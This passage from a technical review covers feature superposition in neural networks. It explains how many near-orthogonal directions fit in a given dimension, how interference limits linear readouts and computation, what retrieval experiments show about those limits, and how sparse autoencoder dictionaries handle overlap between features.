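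The caps can overlap, however, because two directions at exactly the permitted angle each lie on the edge of the other's cap. Only caps of half that angular radius must stay apart, and counting those gives a far weaker upper limit. Counting full-sized caps gives a number of directions that certainly fit, because there is room for another direction as long as the caps don't cover the sphere, but more may be possible.

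Many more are possible in some cases. Two sets of perpendicular axes are mutually unbiased if the cosine between any axis of one and any axis of the other has absolute value $1/\sqrt{d}$. Four dimensions allow three such sets. One consists of the coordinate axes, and the other two consist of vectors whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2, with an even number of minus signs in one set and an odd number in the other. If a vector and its opposite count as one direction, the three sets contain 12 directions, and the cosine between any two has absolute value 0 or 1/2.

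In general, d dimensions allow at most d/2 + 1 mutually unbiased sets of d axes, or d(d + 2)/2 directions (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008, *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations*). For 1,024 dimensions, the limit is 513 sets, or 525,312 directions, with no cosine above 1/32 (about 0.031).

Most of the directions come from a Kerdock code, a list of binary words chosen so that the number of places where two words differ takes only a few values. In 1,024 dimensions, the code has 1,048,576 words of 1,024 bits, and any two differ in 496, 512, 528 or all 1,024 places. Replacing each 0 with 1/32 and each 1 with −1/32 turns a word into a vector of length 1. Two vectors are perpendicular if their words differ in 512 places, and their cosine is 1/32 or −1/32 if the words differ in 496 or 528. Words that differ everywhere give opposite vectors, which lie on the same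 line, so the code supplies 524,288 lines. The coordinate axes supply the remaining 1,024.

By comparison, 525,312 random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a mean max cosine of about 0.15, nearly five times as large. Random directions would need about 24,000 dimensions to bring it down to 0.031, so placement matters considerably for this number of directions.

Abdukhalikov and colleagues report that mathematicians know how to reach the upper limit only when d is an even power of 2, such as 256, 1,024 or 4,096. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) proves that when d is four times an odd number, at most three mutually unbiased sets exist, so 12 dimensions allow only 36 such directions.

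Splitting a space into perpendicular blocks avoids part of this restriction. For example, 768 dimensions divide into three blocks of 256. Each block holds 33,024 directions with cosines of at most 1/16, and directions in different blocks are perpendicular. Together they make 99,072 directions with a coherence of 0.063, while the same number of random directions would have a mean maximum cosine of about 0.16.

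### Alon's bound

The relative advantage of careful placement shrinks when the number of directions is exponentially large. Noga Alon proved the relevant limit in 2003 by bounding how small the rank of the table of cosines can be. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) first states the easy case, in which every cosine between two different directions is at most 1/N in absolute value. The table then has full rank, so N directions still need N dimensions.

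For larger tolerances, Alon's bound puts the number of dimensions at no less than a constant times $\ln N / (\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon))$. Solved for N, it becomes

$$N_{\max} \le e^{C \varepsilon^2 d \ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where C is a constant. Compared with the number that random placement guarantees, the exponent has gained a factor of order ln(1/ε). At a fixed tolerance such as 0.1, careful placement can therefore reduce the coherence of a random set by no more than a constant factor. The possible gain grows only as the tolerance tightens.

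The logarithm can't be dropped from the bound. At a tolerance of $1/\sqrt{d}$, a bound without it would allow the same maximum number of directions in every dimension, but the Kerdock construction supplies about d²/2. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) removes the logarithm for a harder task, preserving all the distances in an arbitrary set of points. That result doesn't limit how many near-orthogonal directions someone can choose.

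None of this shows that a network finds such arrangements, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's doubts about ordinary training apply here too.

### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

For each of 40 published weight matrices (24 SAE dictionaries and 16 layers of a small language model), Borobia and colleagues calculated the lowest mean squared interference that any linear probes could achieve and divided it by the Welch floor. Random matrices of the same shape scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so the learned directions were arranged slightly worse than random ones for limiting interference.

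SAE training itself might have caused the excess. To check this, Borobia and colleagues compared two suites of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained with the same recipe, one on a small language model and one on a copy with random weights. The dictionaries for the random copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, close to the floor at all ten layers, while those for the trained model scored higher at every layer. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model learned. However, only one such pair was available, and latents that never fire also affect the score.

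An excess of at most 20% in the average is small and doesn't suggest that the layer is running out of room. The measurement also doesn't capture the worst pairs, for the reason the copied axes illustrate.

### Overlap and loss

If squared overlaps shrink as 1/d, interference should too, and wider models should predict text better for that reason alone. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this idea in toy networks and then in language models.

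Their toy network resembled that of Elhage and colleagues and had 10,240 features of unequal frequency and a width of 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They added a training term that pulled the feature columns towards length 0 or length 1 to control how many features the network stored. When it stored few, the loss came mainly from the missing features, so its dependence on width varied with the feature frequencies. When it stored all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, for three very different frequency distributions. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

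About d²/2 of the features, mostly the more frequent ones, had columns longer than 1, and their mean squared overlaps were close to the Welch floor. Training had also partly evened out the sizes of these overlaps, which mostly varied less than among random directions, especially when the features had similar frequencies. Less frequent features had larger overlaps with one another. When the frequencies fell off very steeply, the 1/d law no longer held, and the decline was faster and depended on the frequencies.

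For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A model's output layer holds one vector per token and scores possible next tokens by comparing the activation with these vectors. Vocabularies of more than fifty thousand tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. Across the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared cosine between token vectors roughly followed 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

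They did fit the models' prediction losses on four text datasets, using

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

with a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent α came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlap measurement suggests that token vectors spread over most of the available dimensions, but it doesn't show that training arranged them well. Random vectors also have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, and no arrangement of so many vectors could go much lower. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that GPT-2 weights resemble an equiangular tight frame, a set in which every pair of vectors overlaps by the same amount. A mean squared cosine of 1/d isn't enough to establish that resemblance. Tokens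 are also only a stand-in for features, and the output layer may differ from the layers that researchers study with SAEs.

Wider models in these families are usually deeper as well, which further complicates the link to loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They suppose that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, which would leave the exponent near 1, but they did not measure the contributions of width and depth separately. The evidence from the toy experiments that overlap can produce a 1/d law is stronger than the evidence from the fits that it does so in language models.

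*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current scaling laws, while architecture and data change only the coefficients, such as C above. A better design would then lower the whole curve without making it steeper. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs full verification.

Storing every feature is not always worthwhile, even when all are equally useful. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy networks on 10,000 interchangeable features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of ordinary length and shrank the rest almost to zero. These networks still stored more features than they had dimensions, but their loss fell slowly with width. Above a critical width, the networks stored every feature and the loss fell approximately as 1/d.

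Guo and colleagues derived how this critical width depends on the data. With k features present on average, it grows as

$$d^{*} \sim k \ln \frac{N}{k}$$

up to a constant factor, and their trained networks followed the prediction. With k at 50, raising N from 10,000 to 100 million increases the expression less than threefold. Raising k from 50 to 500 with N at 10,000 increases it almost sixfold.

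## How many features can be active at once?

Each active feature adds error to the reading of every other feature it overlaps with, so interference grows with the number of active features, k. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for a million feature directions, any two of which overlap only slightly. But if 200 of these features are active at once, the simplest way of reading the layer falsely detects thousands of others.

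### Noise in a linear readout

Suppose k features are active with strength 1. To read an absent feature j, we take the inner product of the activation with its direction:

$$a_j \cdot x = \sum_{i \text{ active}} a_j \cdot a_i$$

The correct reading is zero. If the directions are random, each term is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The terms partly cancel, so their squares add up rather than their sizes, and the reading has a typical error of

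$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

An active feature's reading is 1 plus an error almost as large as an inactive feature's. A natural rule is to count a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. If we treat the errors as normally distributed, this rule gives the following results for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Active features | Typical error | False detections per input | Active features missed per input |
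|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2.3 |

With 50 active features, an error must reach 4.5 times its typical size to cross the threshold, which happens about three times in a million. With 200, an error only 2.3 times the typical size is enough, so 1.2% of the absent features cross the threshold and false detections outnumber active features by 60 to 1. Raising the threshold to 1 would cut the false detections to three but miss half of the active features.

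With $k$ of $N$ stored features active, a representation needs about $8k \ln N$ dimensions to keep the expected number of false detections below one. For a million stored features and 4,096 dimensions, this formula allows 37 active features, and a more exact calculation allows 45. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of active features, but doubling the stored features from a million adds only 5%.

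These figures assume that all active features are equally strong. A feature with a strength of 0.3 would usually fall below the threshold even without interference. The figures also assume that a feature's direction does not depend on which other features accompany it. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows why this second assumption may fail for the directions an SAE learns. In an SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions and have no offsets, accurate reconstruction pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. Overlap between latents that never fire together does not affect reconstruction. The error could then be smaller than $\sqrt{k/d}$.

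### Guarantees for every combination

The calculation above describes a typical combination of active features, but some combinations are much worse. Among a million random directions, the eight that overlap most with a given feature are enough to push its reading past 0.5 when the feature is absent. The fifty that overlap most would push it to about 3.2.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides guarantees that cover every combination. The simplest uses coherence, the overlap of the worst pair, written μ. Suppose that two different combinations of k features produced the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions, with various coefficients, that cancel exactly. The others would have to cancel the direction with the largest coefficient, but each overlaps it by at most μ, so together they can cancel at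 most a fraction (2k − 1)μ of it. If that is less than 1, the two combinations can't exist, and the activation determines which features are active. The condition is

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11, so the guarantee covers only about five active features. The guarantee depends on the worst pair of directions, so the mean max cosine of 0.08, which would give nearly seven, doesn't apply. The Kerdock construction fits more than a million directions into 4,096 dimensions with a coherence of 1/64, which raises the guarantee to 32. By the Welch bound, no arrangement of a million directions can raise it further.

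The guarantee is so weak because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest in the set and that their effects all add up in the same direction. Under these assumptions, the error in a single reading could reach 5.5 with 50 active features, while the typical error is 0.11.

A second condition, the restricted isometry property, examines groups of directions instead of pairs. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. It has the property for groups of size s if, for every list of strengths z with at most s nonzero entries,

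$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert A z \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

where δ is a number below 1. Any s of the directions then behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If this holds for groups of 2k, two different combinations of k features can't produce the same activation, because their difference has a length above zero. If δ is small enough, a practical method called basis pursuit also finds the right combination. It considers all the lists of strengths that would produce the activation and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

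Random directions are very likely to have this property when d is at least a constant times $k \ln(N/k)$. The logarithm comes from the number of possible groups of k features, which is roughly $e^{k \ln(N/k)}$. The chance that any given group violates the property shrinks exponentially with d, so d must be large enough to offset the number of groups. For a million features, $k \ln(N/k)$ is about 500 when k is 50 and 1,700 when k is 200.

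### Why decoding in several steps helps

Basis pursuit needs fewer dimensions than a linear readout because it accounts for where the interference comes from. A linear readout treats the contributions of the other active features as noise, but anyone who knows which features are active can calculate those contributions exactly and subtract them.

With 200 active features and a threshold of 1.1, the first pass detects about 65 of them, plus 0.3 false ones on average. Subtracting the directions of those 65 from the activation leaves about 135 features and reduces the typical error from 0.22 to 0.18 or less. The next pass can therefore use a lower threshold and find more features, which reduces the error again. A few passes should recover nearly all 200, whereas a single pass with a threshold of 0.5 gives 12,000 false detections. This example assumes every active feature has a strength of exactly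 1, but practical decoders estimate the strengths as they go.

Garg and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of decoding for the case in which every combination of k features must be readable to within a tolerance ε. With unrestricted decoding, on the order of $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions are enough. With linear probes, they proved that $k^2 \log N$ is enough and that at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log\frac{N}{k}$$

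is necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. The requirement grows roughly with the square of the active count.

A sufficient number of dimensions is one that keeps every overlap below ε/k, so that k overlaps can't add up to more than ε. For 50 features and a tolerance of 0.5, every overlap must stay below 0.01. Placing a million directions at random would require about 550,000 dimensions to meet this limit, compared with the 4,096 that give about three false detections on a typical input.

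Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement does much better by applying Alon's rank bound to every large subset of features. If d is too small, each of these subsets contains a feature whose probe picks up more than ε/k from another feature in the subset. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to pick up more than ε/k from at least 2k features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so activating those k features together produces an error above ε.

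Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change how the bound scales. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate inputs that contain a feature from inputs that don't, a plain threshold can too. An SAE encoder with a ReLU or JumpReLU reads features this way in a single pass, so the same limit applies to it, whatever active count its trainer chooses.

Elhage and colleagues argued that features stored as directions are "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. But Garg and colleagues showed that a layer can store features linearly, with enough information to recover them all, and still contain some combinations that no set of linear probes can read.

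### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that must detect every pair of features that occur together. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). One neuron can detect one pair by computing ReLU($f_1 + f_2 - 1$), which is 1 only if both are present. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons.

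Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, again with an offset of −1, so that the neuron responds when at least two features in its subset are present. To detect a particular pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other features sometimes trigger some of these neurons, but if few features are active, most of the neurons are unaffected. The number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, even if the input features are in superposition.

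Errors accumulate when one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with error-correcting layers, which use the ReLU to push readings back towards 0 and 1. A network of width d built this way can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as few features are active at every stage.

Those factors are too large to ignore at realistic sizes. Even the simplest version of the proof, with input features that are not in superposition, uses a width proportional to the eighth power of log N. For a million features, that factor alone exceeds a billion. The theorem establishes how the required width grows, but we can't use it to determine what a layer of 4,096 neurons can compute.

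Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pair of features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) supports this with a small trained network and reports a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer stays frozen at random values. A successful probe for "French and tennis" may therefore find a combination the network never uses.

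The limit on how many features a network can compute is much lower than the limit on how many it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived the lower limit by counting the information in a network's weights. If each feature detects a pair of inputs out of a million, specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, and specifying a million pairs takes 39 million. The weights have to contain all of these bits, and a layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has only 16.8 million weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, n neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such features, but they can store exponentially many directions in n. The construction by Hänni and colleagues doesn't break this limit, because it detects all pairs and the weights therefore don't need to specify which ones.

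Adler and Shavit also came close to the lower limit on the number of neurons with a network that computes M chosen pairs without error, using on the order of $\sqrt{M} \log M$ neurons. The network assigns each pair its own random group of neurons, sends both features to that group, and then corrects for overlap between the groups. The proof assumes that at most two features are active at once. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by a factor that includes $2^v$, and $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$. The lower limit does not assume a particular network design and holds even for two active features, although it is weaker if the outputs may appear in any order.

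These bounds apply to Boolean features, but features in real networks may take many values, and some may be active on most inputs. Shi and colleagues add that the storage bounds concern the activation at one location in a network. Nobody has an equivalent bound for features that several layers store and transform together, and adding up the layers' widths would not give one.

### A test from document retrieval

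Researchers can test these limits with document retrieval, where they know which documents are relevant to each query. A single-vector retrieval model turns each document and each query into one vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. The k documents relevant to a query correspond to k active features, and the model reads them off linearly.

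Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many documents fit in d dimensions if every possible pair of documents must have some query vector that ranks it first. They used no text and trained the document and query vectors directly on the correct answers, adding documents until training failed. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents, but 100 documents needed more than 18. A cubic curve fitted these results closely. At the sizes real models use, the curve gives limits of 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. These are long extrapolations, because the experiments used far fewer dimensions.

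Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, replied that geometry imposes no such curve. Older results show that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, and that fewer are not enough once there are at least 3k + 1 documents. All pairs therefore fit in five dimensions. One way to see this is to give each document its own number t and represent it by the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For the documents numbered a and b, the polynomial

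$$c - (t - a)^2 (t - b)^2$$

is positive at a and b and, if c is small enough, negative at every other document. Its five coefficients are the query vector.

Such an arrangement is useless in practice because relevant and irrelevant documents score almost the same. Bangachev and colleagues measure this difference by the margin, half the gap between the two groups' scores when all vectors have length 1. For a five-dimensional construction with 46 documents, they guarantee a margin of only about one hundred-millionth, so a tiny change to a document could alter the results.

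When every set of k documents must be retrievable and there are many more than k documents, the largest possible margin in any number of dimensions is provably about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Perpendicular document vectors would give about the same margin. A margin of that order takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions for n documents, the same rate as in compressed sensing. Ignoring the constant, this is about 40 dimensions for every pair among a billion documents and 9,200 for every set of 1,000 among ten million. The number of dimensions is therefore unlikely to limit queries with two relevant documents, but it could limit queries with very many.

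The result also undercuts some of Weller and colleagues' figures. They calculated that sets of 1,000 documents among ten million need at least 4,257 dimensions for a margin of 0.1, slightly more than the largest embeddings commonly used in research have. But the largest possible margin for sets of 1,000 is about 0.016, so no number of dimensions would give a margin of 0.1.

The theorem and Garg and colleagues' square law both concern linear readouts of every possible combination, but a retrieval model can place its query vector anywhere, while an activation under the linear representation hypothesis has to be the sum of its features' directions. If activations could also be placed anywhere, on the order of $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions would be enough for a threshold to separate present features from absent ones.

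Part of the measured limit came from the training method. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, which scores documents against each other for each query. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query-document pair separately, and found that the sigmoid loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also tested real embedding models on LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts about what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers. Models with up to 4,096 dimensions generally ranked fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. More dimensions helped, but a lack of dimensions can't be the main problem. The best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the correct documents with its top two results on a version with only the 46 relevant documents, which fits in 12 dimensions.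 Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and the queries together, answered every query correctly.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds the same pattern on more realistic benchmarks, where retrieval models often perform far worse than the arrangement of their document vectors would allow. It also proves that learning to place the queries can be computationally hard for a broad class of training methods, even when suitable positions exist.

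## Is overlap between features always harmful?

Related features tend to lie close together in the dictionaries that researchers extract from language models. If the network uses that arrangement, removing the overlap could remove information. The calculations so far treated overlap only as error caused by the network's lack of room, so the amount of overlap mattered, but it made no difference whether "tennis" overlapped with "Wimbledon" or with "tax law".

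### Neighbours with related meanings

Overlap between features can reflect a meaningful arrangement, such as the circle of weekdays, which later layers may use. Suppose we rebuilt a representation space from a list of its features and the inputs on which each one is present, choosing nearly orthogonal but otherwise random directions. The new space would lose that arrangement, so it might serve the network less well than the original. Adding a table of every pairwise cosine to the list would restore the arrangement, because the cosines fix a set of unit vectors up to rotation and reflection. But for 16,384 directions the table would have 134 million pairs, and somebody would still have to explain the pattern in it.

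It isn't clear how common such patterns are. The team that found the weekday circle also examined about 2,000 clusters of SAE latents from the language model Mistral 7B, and only days of the week and months of the year looked clearly interesting. They judged the clusters by eye from two-dimensional plots, so they could have missed less familiar shapes.

The evidence is stronger for broad topics. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of latents fired within the same 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by these counts alone, without using their directions. When they split the latents into two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

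The groups also occupied different regions of the space. A simple classifier predicted a latent's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Grouping the latents by cosine similarity also gave groups that matched the co-occurrence groups, with agreement 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how tight the clusters are, because with thousands of latents even loose clustering would be highly significant.

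Finer relations were harder to find. Li and colleagues first searched the dictionary for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but found mostly noise. They had more success with the model's own activations, after removing directions unrelated to meaning, such as one that tracked word length. They did not explain why any of this structure forms.

### When correlated features help each other

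*Toy Models of Superposition* mostly used independent features, so the interference from one feature said nothing about whether another was present. In real text, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network that can exploit this. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, as a list of zeros and ones. The network has the same form as the earlier toy model, and its reading of word i has two main parts:

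$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words.

Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for them. It can give both words the same vector, of length 0.71. When the words appear, the activation is 1.41 and each word reads as 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is correct. Half of that reading is signal and half is interference from the other word, so the interference is constructive. If one word appears alone, both words read as 0.5.

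The same thing can happen with many features. If N features vary along only d independent patterns, their covariance matrix has rank d, and a linear network with d dimensions can reconstruct all of them exactly. The interference on feature i is then always $1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2$ times its true value, apart from a constant that the bias handles. This method is principal component analysis, a standard way to compress correlated data. Real text only approximately follows so few patterns, so some errors remain. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of the false readings among these errors.

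Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours constructive interference. In the two-word example, the squared lengths of the columns add up to 1 in the constructive solution and 2 in an antipodal pair. In general, the constructive solution needs a total of d, while a network that filters out interference needs about 1 per stored feature.

The first test used 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations. Starting at six dimensions, just enough for six antipodal pairs, the network switched to pairs and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. In the networks trained on words, clusters such as verbs, names and sports were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding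 weight decay at 800 brought them back.

How well the network recovers a word can depend heavily on the surrounding words. It barely recovered "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it explained more than half of the word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The activation therefore seems to store little about the word itself and mostly evidence for it from other words, such as the band members' surnames. This is enough for reconstruction as long as the usual correlations hold, but a probe for "Beatles" would partly detect the words that usually appear with it.

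A network with 800 dimensions used both constructive interference and filtering. A linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear one. The network has tied weights and is far simpler than a language model, and the paper doesn't give a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. It does show that correlations in the data are enough to form clusters of related features, whether or not later layers use their arrangement.

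### What the spectrum shows

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, a network reuses dimensions for unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". In structural interference, features share dimensions because of how they are related.

Their example of structural interference is a network with three dimensions that represents two games. It places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" in opposite directions along the remaining axis. A method that returns five separate directions doesn't show that they form two groups. The pairwise cosines contain this information, but the groups are hard to see in a shuffled list of thousands of features.

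Ivanov and colleagues therefore study the frame operator, a matrix with d rows and d columns that doesn't depend on the order of the features:

$$F = W W^T = \sum_i W_i W_i^T$$

In the example, F multiplies every vector in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and every vector along the coin's axis by 2. These numbers are its eigenvalues, and the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. When the columns have length 1, each eigenvalue is also the number of features per dimension in its eigenspace, with three features in the plane's two dimensions and two features in the axis's one. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the triangle and the antipodal pair.

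In a real weight matrix, a feature may extend into several eigenspaces. Its spectral measure gives the share of its squared length that lies in each one. The feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by these shares.

The spectrum can reveal connections that don't show up in a single cosine. For example, four directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees all lie in one eigenspace of the frame operator, with eigenvalue 2. The first and third are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, but both overlap with the second. Two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes also give a plane with eigenvalue 2, although those pairs don't interfere with each other. To distinguish such cases, Ivanov and colleagues use the inner products within each group, which they classify by their symmetries.

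They also proved that if a network uses its whole capacity, meaning the dimensionalities of its features add up to exactly d, every feature must lie within a single eigenspace. Each feature's dimensionality has its own upper limit, and these limits add up to d, so the total can equal d only if every feature reaches its limit. A feature can do that only if F stretches its column without turning it. In 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total was close to d. Very sparse features were less neatly confined to single eigenspaces. Nobody has shown that language models use their capacity this fully.

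The frame operator describes how features share space, but not why. Elhage's toy network also arranges independent, interchangeable features in triangles, and their frame operator is the same as that of rock, paper and scissors. Distinguishing incidental from structural interference therefore requires information about the data, starting with which features occur together.

### Overlap that never takes effect

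Costa and Tolooshams combine a dictionary's geometry with its use. For two latents with directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ of length 1, they define the effective interference as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both latents fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs.

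A latent for the token "cat" and a latent for the token "dog" might have a cosine of 0.8. Each activation belongs to one token, so if the latents respond only to their own tokens, they never fire together, and their effective interference is zero despite the large overlap. A second pair has a cosine of only 0.05 but fires together on 10% of inputs, and the product of the two latents' firing strengths averages 4 on those inputs. Its effective interference is 0.05 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.02. A measure based on cosines alone would wrongly rank the first pair as interfering more.

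The zero applies only to the reconstruction, because effective interference is measured after the encoder has determined which latents fire. If "cat" is present with strength 5 and the encoder uses the dictionary direction for "dog" to detect "dog", the raw score for "dog" is 4. The SAE still has to suppress that score with a threshold, an offset or a different encoder direction.

Costa and Tolooshams call a positive value constructive and a negative one destructive. These terms describe whether a pair makes the reconstruction longer or shorter, not whether it makes it better or worse. Two perpendicular latents that both fire with strength 1 produce a vector with a squared length of 2. If their cosine is 0.5 instead, the squared length is 3, so the interference is constructive. The longer vector may be closer to the original activation or further from it, depending on the activation. Constructive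 interference in this sense therefore doesn't always help, whereas in the "Beatles" example the surrounding words did improve the reading.

An SAE can deal with overlap between active latents in four ways. Suppose two latents have dictionary directions with a cosine of 0.5, and both should fire with strength 1. If the encoder projects the input onto the first latent's dictionary direction, it gets 1.5, because the second latent contributes 0.5.

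- Training can turn the two directions towards a right angle, the only option if the encoder and dictionary share unit-length directions and there is no offset.
- An offset of −0.5 corrects the reading. It cancels only the average contribution, however, so if the second latent's strength rises to 2, the first reads as 1.5.
- Shortening the encoder row to 2/3 also gives a reading of 1, but when the second latent's strength is 2, the first reads as 1.33.
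- A separate encoder direction, perpendicular to the second latent's dictionary direction, gives the correct reading at any strength. Different combinations of latents need different encoder directions, so one fixed encoder can only approximate this for all of them.

The fourth way is the tilted probe from the 80-degree example, and most SAEs have the freedom to use it.

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation separately. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active at once. In the most restricted version of each design, the overall overlap between directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak, because training separated the latents that fired together and left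 the rest overlapping.

With separate encoder directions, latents that often fired strongly together tended to have positive cosines, but their encoder rows picked up little from one another. The absolute values of the interactions added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Their net contribution, after positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, was about 15–25%. So interactions between latents are a large part of what an SAE produces, and training doesn't generally minimise them. Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that any of these patterns makes a dictionary more interpretable.

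### Penalising overlap

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training directly discourages overlap in *OrtSAE*, which they designed to prevent feature absorption and feature composition. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for "starts with E" fires on every such word except "elephant", which has its own latent. In feature composition, independent features such as "red" and "square" merge into a latent for "red square".

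Both faults produce overlapping directions. If "starts with E" and the rest of what defines "elephant" are perpendicular and equally strong, a latent that combines them has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent. Korznikov and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on each latent's nearest neighbour:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(v_i, v_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so each step split the dictionary at random into eight parts and searched for neighbours only within each part. Two similar latents therefore land in the same part in about one step in eight.

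They trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. The mean cosine with the nearest neighbour fell by a factor of 2.7, almost to the level of random directions. Other results were mixed:

| Measure | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Feature absorption | 65% lower |
| Feature composition | 15% lower |
| Distinct features | 9% more |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 6% better |
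| Other practical tests | About the same |
| Automated interpretability score | About the same |
| Variance explained | Slightly lower |
| Effect on the language model's predictions | Nearly identical |

The first three rows are for an average of 70 active latents. Absorption fell sharply with little loss of accuracy, so much of the overlap in an ordinary SAE's dictionary isn't needed for reconstruction. Making the directions almost as spread out as random ones barely improved results on most practical tests.

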